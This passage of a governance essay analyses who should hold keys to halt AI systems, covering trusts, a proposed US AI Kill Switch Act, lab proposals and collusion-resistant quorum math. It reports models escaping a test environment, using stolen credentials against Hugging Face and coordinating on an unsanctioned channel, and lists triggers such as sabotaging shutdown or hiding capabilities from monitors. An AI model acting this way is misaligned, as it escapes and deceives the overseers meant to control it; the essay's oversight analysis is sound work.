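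Anthropic chose the first five trustees, including Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Richard Fontaine, the head of the Center for a New American Security, joined in 2025. The departures show that it is hard to find people who understand AI policy and have no other role in it.

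The trust does well on equity and on protection from managers, but less well on protection from investors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and shareholders are the most likely to lose money from a halt. The trust's power is also indirect, because trustees who wanted to stop a system would have to work through the directors, who would have to instruct the company's managers.

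OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In September 2024, OpenAI named Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, as the committee's chair, with Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as members. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee at the same time. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general published conditions under which the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.

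The committee is less independent financially. The foundation held about a quarter of the company's shares after the restructuring, so blocking a profitable model would reduce the wealth of the nonprofit the committee belongs to. D'Angelo also runs Quora, whose Poe service offers models from OpenAI and its competitors. The foundation's board chooses its own members, which gives them some protection from the company's managers but gives outsiders no say in who replaces them.

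Both bodies are based in the United States, so a single government has jurisdiction over them. Neither body could provide independence from that government, even if its members had no financial ties.

### Can an employee be an independent keyholder?

Employees know a system better than outsiders do and can often respond sooner, but their employer can dismiss them. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

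The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

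The dispute shows a difficulty for stop keys, whoever is right. If OpenAI's account is correct, a company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss a keyholder, but if the researchers' account is correct, it can use the same procedure to remove one whose contact with outsiders is inconvenient. Outsiders may be unable to tell the two cases apart for months, whereas a decision to halt a system may be needed within minutes. A dismissal for either reason may also make the remaining colleagues more cautious.

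An employee could still hold one key among several, as long as nobody counts that person as independent. The scheme could separate the key from the job, so that a dismissed employee's key keeps working until an outside body has reviewed the dismissal. The company would have to accept that someone it no longer trusted held a working key for a few weeks, although the quorum would limit that risk.

### A sample conflict-of-interest test

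The six questions can become rules for choosing outside keyholders. The thresholds below are examples, and the three candidates are invented. Vera Lindholm is a professor of computer security, Marcus Teo is a former engineer at the operator, and Grace Wanjiru is a retired judge.

| Rule | Lindholm | Teo | Wanjiru |
|---|---|---|---|
| No work for an AI developer in the past three years | Passes | Fails: left the operator 18 months ago | Passes |
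| No shares in an AI developer, and no more than 5 percent of income or research money from one | Fails: the operator provides 30 percent of her laboratory's budget | Fails: owns shares in the operator | Passes |
| Too few keyholders from any one country to form a quorum | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| No work for an AI developer for two years after the term | Agrees | Refuses: plans to work as a consultant to AI companies | Agrees |
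| No pay for the role except the fund's fixed fee | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| No employer or sponsor can take the key away | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Lindholm would pass if her university replaced the operator's money, although she might still worry about her students' chances of being hired there. Teo would pass if he sold his shares, waited another 18 months and gave up his consulting plans. Only Wanjiru passes now, and she knows the least about AI. She could learn, as ICANN lets its representatives do, but a panel made up only of people like her would need expert help to judge an emergency. The appointing body could hire Teo to advise the panel without giving him a key. It would then need a second adviser with no ties to the operator, because keyholders who got all their facts from Teo would be exposed to his conflicts of interest.

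## Labs, governments and independent parties as keyholders

Labs, governments and independent parties could all hold stop keys, but they know different things and have different reasons to halt a system or leave it running. The lab that runs a system knows most about it, and only a government has the legal power to make an unwilling lab stop. Independent parties with no ties to the AI industry would have to rely on others to tell them what the system was doing.

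### Two cases from the summer of 2026

On June 12, 2026, a US government order led to the shutdown of two commercial AI models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that export controls now applied to any use of the models abroad or by foreign persons inside the United States. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, or get around its safeguards, and that the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

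Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned off both models for all its customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the stop was wrongful.

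The following month, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model still in internal testing. Anadolu Agency reported that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to pursue a narrow test objective. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

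### Labs as keyholders

An operator has the best evidence about its own system because its staff can read the activity logs, repeat tests and examine the model. They can still miss things, as OpenAI's staff did with its supposedly isolated agents. The operator can halt its own servers without anyone's permission, so a stop key would add to its power only where copies run on other people's machines.

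An operator that halts its system loses revenue immediately and may lose customers permanently. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. A disaster would also cost the operator money, but other people would bear much of the harm.

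A halt is worthwhile if the chance that the system is dangerous, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the cost of the halt. Suppose a halt would cost everyone together $200 million and a dangerous system would do $20 billion of harm. The halt is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1 percent. But suppose the operator would lose only $100 million from the halt and $1 billion from the disaster. If it considered only its own finances, it would keep the system running until the chance of danger reached 10 percent, even though the public would need a halt at anything above 1 percent.

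Making companies pay for the harm they cause would narrow this gap. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to remain liable for careless conduct even if they comply with new safety laws. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability alone wouldn't make it take full account of a very large disaster.

Labs sometimes hold back even when it puts them at a disadvantage. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). These decisions weaken the view that labs respond only to money. But both companies chose when to pause, and they delayed future products. Turning off a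 model that customers already use is harder, and the operator is more likely to fail to stop it when necessary than to stop it unnecessarily.

A rival lab understands the technology but has nearly the opposite incentives. Halting a competitor's model may bring it customers, so it could profit from a stop even if the model posed no danger. In the June case, a company helped bring about a halt without holding a key, because its claim of a jailbreak was enough to alarm officials. The official quoted by Axios did not say whether that company competed with Anthropic. Rivals might also agree to ignore each other's risks, since a lab that signs a halt could later face one itself.

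Rivals would therefore be more useful for reporting problems than for holding keys. ControlAI campaigns for limits on AI, and its *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that a developer who spots a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. A rival able to contact the keyholders directly could raise the alarm sooner, and keyholders with no stake in either company could check the evidence.

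### Governments as keyholders

Governments have emergency staff, classified intelligence and the power to demand documents. They also see attacks across many companies, whereas each lab sees mainly its own systems. But governments depend on the operator for most of what they know about a particular model.

A government that orders a halt bears little of the operator's lost revenue, although its own agencies may use the system and voters may blame it for the disruption. It would also take much of the blame for a disaster it could have prevented. It is therefore readier than the operator to order a halt, but it may do so for political or strategic reasons that have little to do with how dangerous the system is, such as punishing a company that criticized it, helping a favoured competitor or keeping a useful technology from other countries.

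The official who spoke to Axios said that Mythos had to remain locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. So the length of the stop depended partly on the government's defences, not only on repairs to the model. Officials can reasonably want time to prepare for a new hacking tool, but the decision also cut off customers in other countries, who had no vote in choosing the government that made it.

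Strategic motives can also make a government too slow to act. It might leave a dangerous system running because its army depends on the system or because a halt would help a rival state. President Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up as a reason for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The US government has also taken ownership stakes in technology companies. If it owned part of an AI developer, it would lose money from a halt, like other shareholders. Governments could therefore make either error, depending on whose system is in question and who is in office.

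### Independent parties as keyholders

Independent keyholders who pass strict conflict-of-interest tests gain nothing from a rival's trouble and lose no revenue from a halt. In the example above, they would have no financial reason to depart from the public's threshold of 1 percent. But they would have difficulty estimating whether the chance of danger is 0.1 percent or 5 percent, because they see only what others show them.

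Experience with outside evaluators suggests that good access will be hard to get. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs were letting evaluators in but not giving them everything the companies had promised. Even well-meaning labs have intellectual property to protect, and the arrangement is expensive and inconvenient for them. Mowshowitz also doubted that anyone could write requirements for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. Keyholders outside the company would probably see less than these evaluators do.

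Independent keyholders may repeat the errors of whoever informs them. They will tend to miss necessary stops if the operator supplies all the facts, and they may order a stop without good cause if the facts come from a frightened official or a competitor. It would be safer if embedded evaluators could brief the keyholders directly, without the operator's approval, and if security alerts reached the keyholders and the operator at the same time.

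Fear of blame could also make independent keyholders reluctant to halt a system. Under a stop command, the keyholders who signed could be identified and blamed if the halt proved to be a mistake. If none of seven keyholders signed, each could point to the other six. Under an expiring licence, withholding signatures causes the halt, so the same fear would push keyholders to renew.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

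US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would apply to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would cover companies that offer such a system to others and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would exempt those that operate or offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

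Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules, which would account for the risk to critical infrastructure. The department would consider a graduated approach, in which a company might slow a system, disable one of its capabilities or move customers to an older version before shutting it down.

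An emergency order would require a "covered incident" outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
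- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions without permission.

Because three of the four require no deaths or damage, officials could act before a disaster. They could not act on a prediction alone, since an incident must already have occurred. An order would then work as follows:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that an incident has occurred.
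2. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident.
3. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable. It also preserves the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and notifies users.
4. The company confirms that it has complied, and officials verify this through records, audits or inspections. The Secretary reports to Congress.
5. The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and may ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days.

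The bill sets no expiry date for orders. It allows fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking its general rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A system that earns $7.3 billion a year brings in $20 million a day, so the operator of a system that earns more could lose less by paying the fine than by halting it. The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, but that takes time.

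Anadolu Agency pointed out that Homeland Security would have no access to the company's servers, so the company could prevent a halt by refusing the order. The Secretary must consult two other officials but could order a halt without their consent, and all three serve the same president. No independent party is involved until after the order, when judges may review it. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from disclosure under freedom of information laws, so outside experts might be unable to check the reasons for a halt.

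On November 26, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on January 3. Democrats will control both chambers after that, but Columbia University professor Steven Cohen expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they passed, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

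### The case for the bill and the case against it

In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill's sponsors argue that no law requires the developers of powerful AI systems to be able to shut them down. They cite the Hugging Face break-in, what they call the awkward use of an export law against Anthropic, and an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. That result does not show whom voters would trust to use it.

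The bill fits neither incident well. The break-in began during a structured test, and at least one of the models was unreleased, so Anadolu Agency and Broadband Breakfast questioned whether the bill would have applied. Officials could reply that the models had left the test once they attacked another company's computers. The claimed jailbreak of Mythos was a warning that people might misuse the model, but insufficient safeguards are not among the bill's four triggers, so officials would have to argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Congress could settle both doubts by rewording the definitions.

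Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argued against the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thought it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion. This is a good objection to relying on the order alone, but the bill also requires companies to maintain their own means of stopping an AI system, which they could use before officials finish consulting one another.

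Thierer also objects that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, and kept another as its own policy. This is some evidence that companies treat legal compliance as a separate exercise, but it also suggests that a legal minimum need not become the most a company does. A working off switch is also easier to test than a general promise to be careful.

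Thierer also warned that the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage because US law doesn't bind Chinese ones. Maintaining a switch would probably cost little for a company that earns $500 million from one system. The company would lose more if customers chose a foreign model because they feared losing service without warning. Clear limits on when officials could order a halt would reduce that fear.

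The danger of abuse is the most serious of these objections. Thierer called a government switch over communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". Critics of a proposed "internet kill switch" in 2010 feared it would threaten free speech and create a single point of failure. According to Reason, Congress abandoned the idea partly for those reasons. But the government would still have some power to force a stop if the new bill were rejected, because the Commerce Department has already brought one about under an export law. The bill would add published triggers, a duty to act proportionately and a report to Congress. Requiring independent keyholders to agree to a halt would protect companies better than any of these, because it would apply before the halt rather than after.

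### What lab leaders proposed in November

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that Anthropic asked on June 10 for government power to block risky models, two days before the Commerce Department acted against it. Amodei returned to the subject on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), opposing a complete pause in AI development but proposing five principles for legislation.

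Under this plan, the government could block a model's release as well as its training or use inside the company. Government agencies, or testing organizations they license, would look for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A defined administrative process would guard against the kind of arbitrary or secret decisions Anthropic complained of in June. The kill switch bill, by contrast, deals mainly with systems that companies already offer to customers.

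Companies would also have to assess risks before training, give embedded evaluators access and meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable. They might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defected could endanger the public.

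Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own proposal the same day. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to raise those limits as safety methods improve. A lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first one, it would have to show that people could still monitor what its models were doing. Altman and Brockman would judge capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and by other tests.

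OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people doesn't specify who would check that labs respected the limits or what would happen if a lab didn't, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The proposal gives governments no specific role. OpenAI calculates its perplexity figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

This arrangement would leave decisions to the labs, which are likely to miss cases where their own systems should be stopped. Competition could partly correct that, because each lab would have a reason to hold the others to the agreed limits. But a lab can enforce a limit on its rivals only if it can see what they are doing. OpenAI acknowledged that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed similar standards.

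Amodei's plan gives more power to people outside the company, but neither plan gives them a stop key. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further. They have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported.

### What the United States and China said about human control

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of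 America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

The term "human control" doesn't specify which humans. It would cover a system that only Chinese officials could stop, or one that only its American operator could stop. Neither the Chinese nor the American government offered the other, or any independent party, a say in halting its systems.

The two countries had made more practical progress in September, when the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline lets the two sides share information but does not let either stop the other's AI systems. ControlAI has proposed a broader arrangement in which a leader who found evidence of danger could warn other governments, and all of them could halt similar systems together. The existing hotline could carry such a warning, but the governments have not agreed on how they would respond.

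### Why a panel should include more than one class

| Class | What it can see | What a stop costs it | What a missed stop costs it | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Logs, test results and the model itself | Revenue, customers and its lead over rivals | Damages and reputation, but only part of the harm | Missed stop |
| Rival lab | The technology in general, but little of the operator's evidence | Nothing, and it may gain customers | Harm to the public and perhaps stricter rules for all labs | Wrongful stop |
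| Government | Intelligence, reports from many companies and documents it can demand | Disruption, and perhaps a strategic advantage | Public blame and damage to national security | Either, depending on its political and strategic aims |
| Independent party | Whatever others disclose | Little money, but blame if the stop was a mistake | Its share of the public harm and some blame | Missed stop if the operator controls the facts |

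The case for mixing the three classes of keyholder is that different pressures could lead each to a bad decision. In a dispute like the one in June, a government that wanted a halt would have to convince independent keyholders, who could ask for the written evidence that Anthropic said it never received. In June, they might have approved a narrower measure, such as disabling the models' hacking abilities while engineers examined the jailbreak. If an operator kept a dangerous system running to protect its revenue, the government and the independent keyholders could halt it together. Independent keyholders would often have the deciding vote, so they would need the best access to evidence and the strongest protection from pressure.

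Giving an operator a key needs particular care, because the operator's vote is often predictable. Suppose any three of five keyholders can halt a system, and the operator holds one key and always refuses to sign. Three of the other four must then agree to halt it. If the system instead runs on an expiring licence that three of the five must renew, an operator that always signs needs only two of the other four to keep it running. An appointing body could avoid both effects by requiring the operator to present evidence but giving it no key.

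Mixing classes of keyholders has a drawback, because any class whose consent is required can block a stop. Keyholders' different interests help little if they all rely on the same report. They need separate sources of information, such as the operator's logs, the government's intelligence and an embedded evaluator who reports directly to the panel.

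## Quorum rules that resist collusion

Once an appointing body has decided which classes will hold keys, it must decide how many keyholders have to sign a stop, and in what combination. A plain k-of-n rule treats all keyholders as interchangeable. That is safe if they act independently, but much less safe if several answer to the same organization.

### The chance of a corrupt quorum

Suppose each of n keyholders has the same chance p of being corrupt, meaning willing to misuse the key, and that one person's corruption makes nobody else's more likely. The chance that at least k of them are corrupt is

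P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i from k to n.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i people out of n, and each term is the chance that exactly i keyholders are corrupt. Take seven keyholders, each 5 percent likely to be corrupt, and a quorum of three:

- exactly three corrupt: 35 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁴ = 0.356 percent
- exactly four corrupt: 35 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95³ = 0.019 percent
- five or more corrupt: 0.0006 percent

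The total risk is about 0.38 percent. With a quorum of five, only the last line counts, so the risk falls to about six in a million.

These figures are very sensitive to p, which is usually a guess. When p is small, doubling it multiplies the risk by nearly 2ᵏ. If each keyholder were 10 percent likely to be corrupt, the risk would rise to 2.6 percent for a quorum of three and to 176 in a million for a quorum of five.

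The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose three of the seven keyholders do whatever their shared employer tells them, and the employer is also 5 percent likely to turn corrupt. With a quorum of three, the employer can order a stop alone, so the risk of a corrupt stop is at least 5 percent. The chance that the employer stays honest while three of the other four keyholders are corrupt brings the total to 5.05 percent. That is 13 times the risk with seven independent keyholders.

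The three employees form a bloc, a group likely to act or fail together because its members share an employer, a state, a funder or a technical system. Adding people would not reduce the danger from this bloc. If the panel grew to 20 and the quorum stayed at three, the employer could still order a stop alone, and corrupt outsiders would have more potential accomplices. A panel of five independent keyholders with a quorum of three has a risk of 0.12 percent, less than a fortieth of the risk for a panel of seven that includes a bloc. An appointing body should therefore look for blocs before it considers the panel's size.

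### The one-in-a-million claim

PTI's one-in-a-million limit on the risk of a conspiracy against the root key assumes that 5 percent of trusted people are dishonest. Guðmundsson wrote in *Root Signing Ceremony*, an article for the internet company Cloudflare, that this rate was "formally in the specification". Kolkman (2015) quoted the passage in *My View Of The DNSSEC Root Key Signing Ceremony*.

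The designers may simply have picked one in a million as a round number. Lamb (2010), who worked on the root key for ICANN, advised other operators in *DNSSEC Tutorial* on setting an acceptable level of risk. Lamb's notes on insider collusion read, "pick a number: 1 in a million?" PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the three-of-seven and five-of-seven quorums but gives neither the 5 percent rate nor the one-in-a-million target.

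The original staffing plan, in *Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremonies Guide* (Schlyter, Ljunggren and Lamb, 2010), assigned five pairs of staff to each site: ceremony administrators, internal witnesses, system administrators who deal with technical faults, holders of the combination to the safe containing the signing devices, and holders of the combination to the safe containing the crypto officers' deposit boxes. Conspirators could reach the safes without the system administrators, but under the normal procedure they would need at least one person from each of the other four pairs and three of the seven crypto officers.

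If 5 percent of people are dishonest, the chance that a pair includes at least one dishonest person is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. The chance that each of the four pairs has one, and that three officers are also dishonest, is 0.0975⁴ × 0.00376, or about one in 2.9 million for each site. For the two sites together, it is no more than about one in 1.5 million. The claim is therefore correct on its own assumptions. Lamb counted five insiders as the minimum instead of four, which would make a conspiracy even less likely.

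It is reasonable to assume that the crypto officers are independent, because PTI's policy requires them to come from separate organizations, but not that the staff are, because they share an employer. If the operator has a 5 percent chance of turning corrupt and its staff follow orders, the risk at one site is 0.05 × 0.00376, or about one in 5,300. Lamb recommended combining access controls, safes and quorums to make collusion less likely, but multiplying the probabilities is valid only if different people with different loyalties control each barrier.

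The calculation also assumes that conspirators follow the normal procedure. Kolkman explained that in an emergency, ICANN's staff would drill open the deposit boxes, tear open the sealed bags and use the officers' cards themselves. The PIN would not stop them, because PTI's policy sets it to 11223344 on every card. Conspiring staff could do the same without the help of any crypto officer. If one person from each of the four pairs is enough, the risk rises to about one in 11,000, and if the operator itself turns corrupt, the risk is 5 percent.

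Crypto officers would still probably discover the damage at a later ceremony. In a 2011 discussion among internet engineers, *bootstrapping using a quorum of witnesses*, one contributor described the root key's protections as tamper-evident, not absolutely tamper-proof. That may be enough for the root key, because ICANN can replace it after a theft. Lamb considered undetected access the worst case and wanted operators to focus on detecting attacks they could not fully prevent.

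Detection is less useful for a stop key. Everyone notices a wrongful stop immediately, but by then the system is down. By contrast, a dangerous system could run on forged licences for months before anyone noticed. An operator's staff should therefore never be able to get enough credentials to act alone, even in an emergency.

### The Ronin bridge theft

In March 2022, thieves stole about $620 million in cryptocurrency from the Ronin bridge, which moved funds between the online game Axie Infinity and the Ethereum network. Nine computers called validators held keys to the bridge, and five had to sign each withdrawal. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, said it ran four of the nine. A separate organization, the Axie DAO, ran another.

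In November 2021, the Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf while the network was overloaded. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody revoked the permission. Intruders who broke into Sky Mavis's systems could therefore obtain five signatures, enough to empty the bridge. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user could not withdraw money. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers.

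If the nine validators had been independent and each 5 percent likely to fail, the chance of five failing would have been about one in 30,000. With four of them under Sky Mavis, and Sky Mavis itself 5 percent likely to fail, the risk would have been about 1.1 percent. The forgotten permission raised it to 5 percent, because a single break-in was enough. At these illustrative rates, two ordinary administrative decisions could make a five-of-nine rule about as safe as a single key.

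The official list of validators would not have shown the last of these changes. An appointing body needs to know who can make each key sign, including through shared software, delegated permissions and backup copies, and to check again whenever this access changes. Validators sign automatically, whereas people who examine each order before signing might have caught the theft, but they would add little protection if one company's system stored all their keys.

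After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the quorum to eight of nine. That made another theft harder, but it also let any two validators block a withdrawal, which would inconvenience the bridge's customers. A blocked stop command would be more serious because it could leave a dangerous AI running.

### Blocking sets

A blocking set is a group large enough to prevent an order by refusing to sign it. Under a k-of-n rule, any n − k + 1 keyholders form one, because only k − 1 others remain. Raising the quorum therefore makes wrongful stops less likely but lets a smaller group cause a missed stop.

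The table below shows both risks for seven keyholders at the same 5 percent rate, assuming everyone is reachable. In the columns marked "bloc", three of the seven follow one employer.

| Quorum | Keyholders needed to block | Corrupt group can order a stop: independent | Corrupt group can order a stop: bloc | Corrupt group can block a stop: independent | Corrupt group can block a stop: bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
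| 3 of 7 | 5 | 0.38% | 5.0% | 0.0006% | 0.07% |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 0.02% | 0.9% | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 0.0006% | 0.07% | 0.38% | 5.0% |

An employer that controls three of seven keys can order a stop alone if the rule requires three keys, and can block one alone if it requires five. It can do neither only if the rule requires four. In general, if a panel has n keyholders and a stop requires k of them, a bloc of b keyholders can neither order nor block a stop when k is at least b + 1 and no more than n − b. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 2b + 1, so a panel with a bloc of three needs at least seven members, and one with a bloc of four, as at Ronin, needs at least nine. Ronin's original five-of-nine rule would have met both conditions if the fifth key had been separate from the bloc's four.

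For an expiring licence, the two risks change places, because refusing to sign is what halts the system.

Requiring unanimity is the strongest protection against misuse. In a debate about the root key, a participant signing as drc (2008) asked why anyone would let it be used without the agreement of everyone who held a part. A root key ceremony can wait if someone objects, because ICANN plans it weeks ahead. But requiring unanimity for a stop command would be dangerous, because one corrupt or frightened keyholder could block it. If each of seven independent keyholders has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 30 percent.

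### Requiring agreement across classes

A quorum can also depend on who the keyholders are. In his 1979 paper on secret sharing, Shamir suggested giving important people more shares. If a company's cheques require three shares, a president with three can sign alone, a vice-president with two needs one colleague, and three executives with one each can sign together.

Extra shares can also force two groups to cooperate. Kletnieks (2010), in *Web expert on his 'catastrophe' key for the internet*, imagined dividing the root key into 12 shares, with six for ICANN and one for each of six outsiders. If signing took 11 shares, ICANN would need at least five outsiders, and the outsiders could do nothing without ICANN. But any two outsiders could block a signature. If signing took nine shares, ICANN would still need at least three outsiders, but it would take four outsiders to block a signature.

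Gustavus Simmons's 1988 paper *How to (Really) Share a Secret* describes a more direct approach, which he called a compartmented scheme. Each group has its own threshold, and nobody can recover the secret until every group has met its threshold. One way to build such a scheme for two countries is to choose two random-looking numbers that add up to the secret and give one to each country. Each country then divides its number among its officials using Shamir's method. Even if every official in one country conspired, they would learn nothing about the secret.

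Tamir Tassa's *Hierarchical Threshold Secret Sharing* (2007) shows how to let any three bank employees approve a transfer, provided that at least one is a manager. In Shamir's method, the secret is the constant term of a polynomial, the part that does not depend on x. Tassa gave managers points on the polynomial itself and other employees points on its derivative. Differentiation removes the constant term, so ordinary employees cannot recover the secret without a manager, however many of them conspire. A stop key could use the same method to require any five signatures, with at least one from an independent party.

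These methods are necessary only when a single key is to be divided. If each keyholder signs separately, the machine can store a class label beside each public key and count the signatures from each class. The appointing body must then protect the labels as carefully as the keys, because anyone who could relabel a lab's key as independent could defeat the rule.

### A rule for nine keys

Suppose labs, governments and independent parties hold three stop keys each. A workable rule would require signatures from at least two of the three keyholders in at least two of these groups. Two government keyholders and two independent keyholders could then halt a system without any lab. Three government keyholders, one lab keyholder and one independent keyholder would have five signatures but could not halt it, because only the government group would have a majority.

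No class can order or block a stop alone. Because some groups of four succeed while some groups of five fail, giving certain keyholders extra votes could not reproduce the rule. A single key could still support it through two layers of Shamir's method. The key's creator would split it into three parts, any two of which are enough to reconstruct it, and then split each part in the same way among the three keyholders of a different class.

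The table compares this rule with a plain five-of-nine quorum. Each independent keyholder, and each bloc, is 5 percent likely to be corrupt.

| | Majorities in two classes | Any five of nine |
|---|---|---|
| All nine act independently | 1 in 6,400 | 1 in 30,000 |
| The three labs act as a bloc | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 610 |
| Every class acts as a bloc | 1 in 138 | 1 in 138 |

Under either rule, corrupt keyholders are as likely to be able to block a stop as to order one. The plain quorum is safer when all keyholders are independent, because it always requires five signatures, while the cross-class rule can be met with four. The cross-class rule is about twice as safe when the labs act together, because they need two allies from the same class rather than any two. If every class is a bloc, the rules are equally weak. Cross-class rules work only if the appointing body also keeps blocs from forming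 across or within the other classes, for example by choosing governments that are not close allies.

The cross-class rule also works better if the labs refuse to sign whatever the evidence. A plain quorum would then need five of the other six keyholders, and the chance that enough of them are corrupt to block a stop is 3.3 percent. Under the cross-class rule, that chance is 1.4 percent, because those refusing must include two members of the same class. Requiring a majority in all three classes would reduce the chance of a corrupt stop to about one in 2.6 million if all keyholders were independent. But the labs could then block every stop, which far outweighs the extra protection against wrongful stops.

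### Joint approval of training runs and chip licences

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed joint control of AI hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Several parties would have to approve especially risky training runs, and chips could enforce this by checking the parties' cryptographic signatures. They compared the idea to permissive action links, which lock nuclear weapons until authorized people unlock them.

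Under this arrangement, a blocking set can prevent a dangerous run before it starts, but a government or rival lab with enough allies could also block a safe one. To stop a run that they discover is dangerous after it has begun, the keyholders would need a stop command or an approval that expires.

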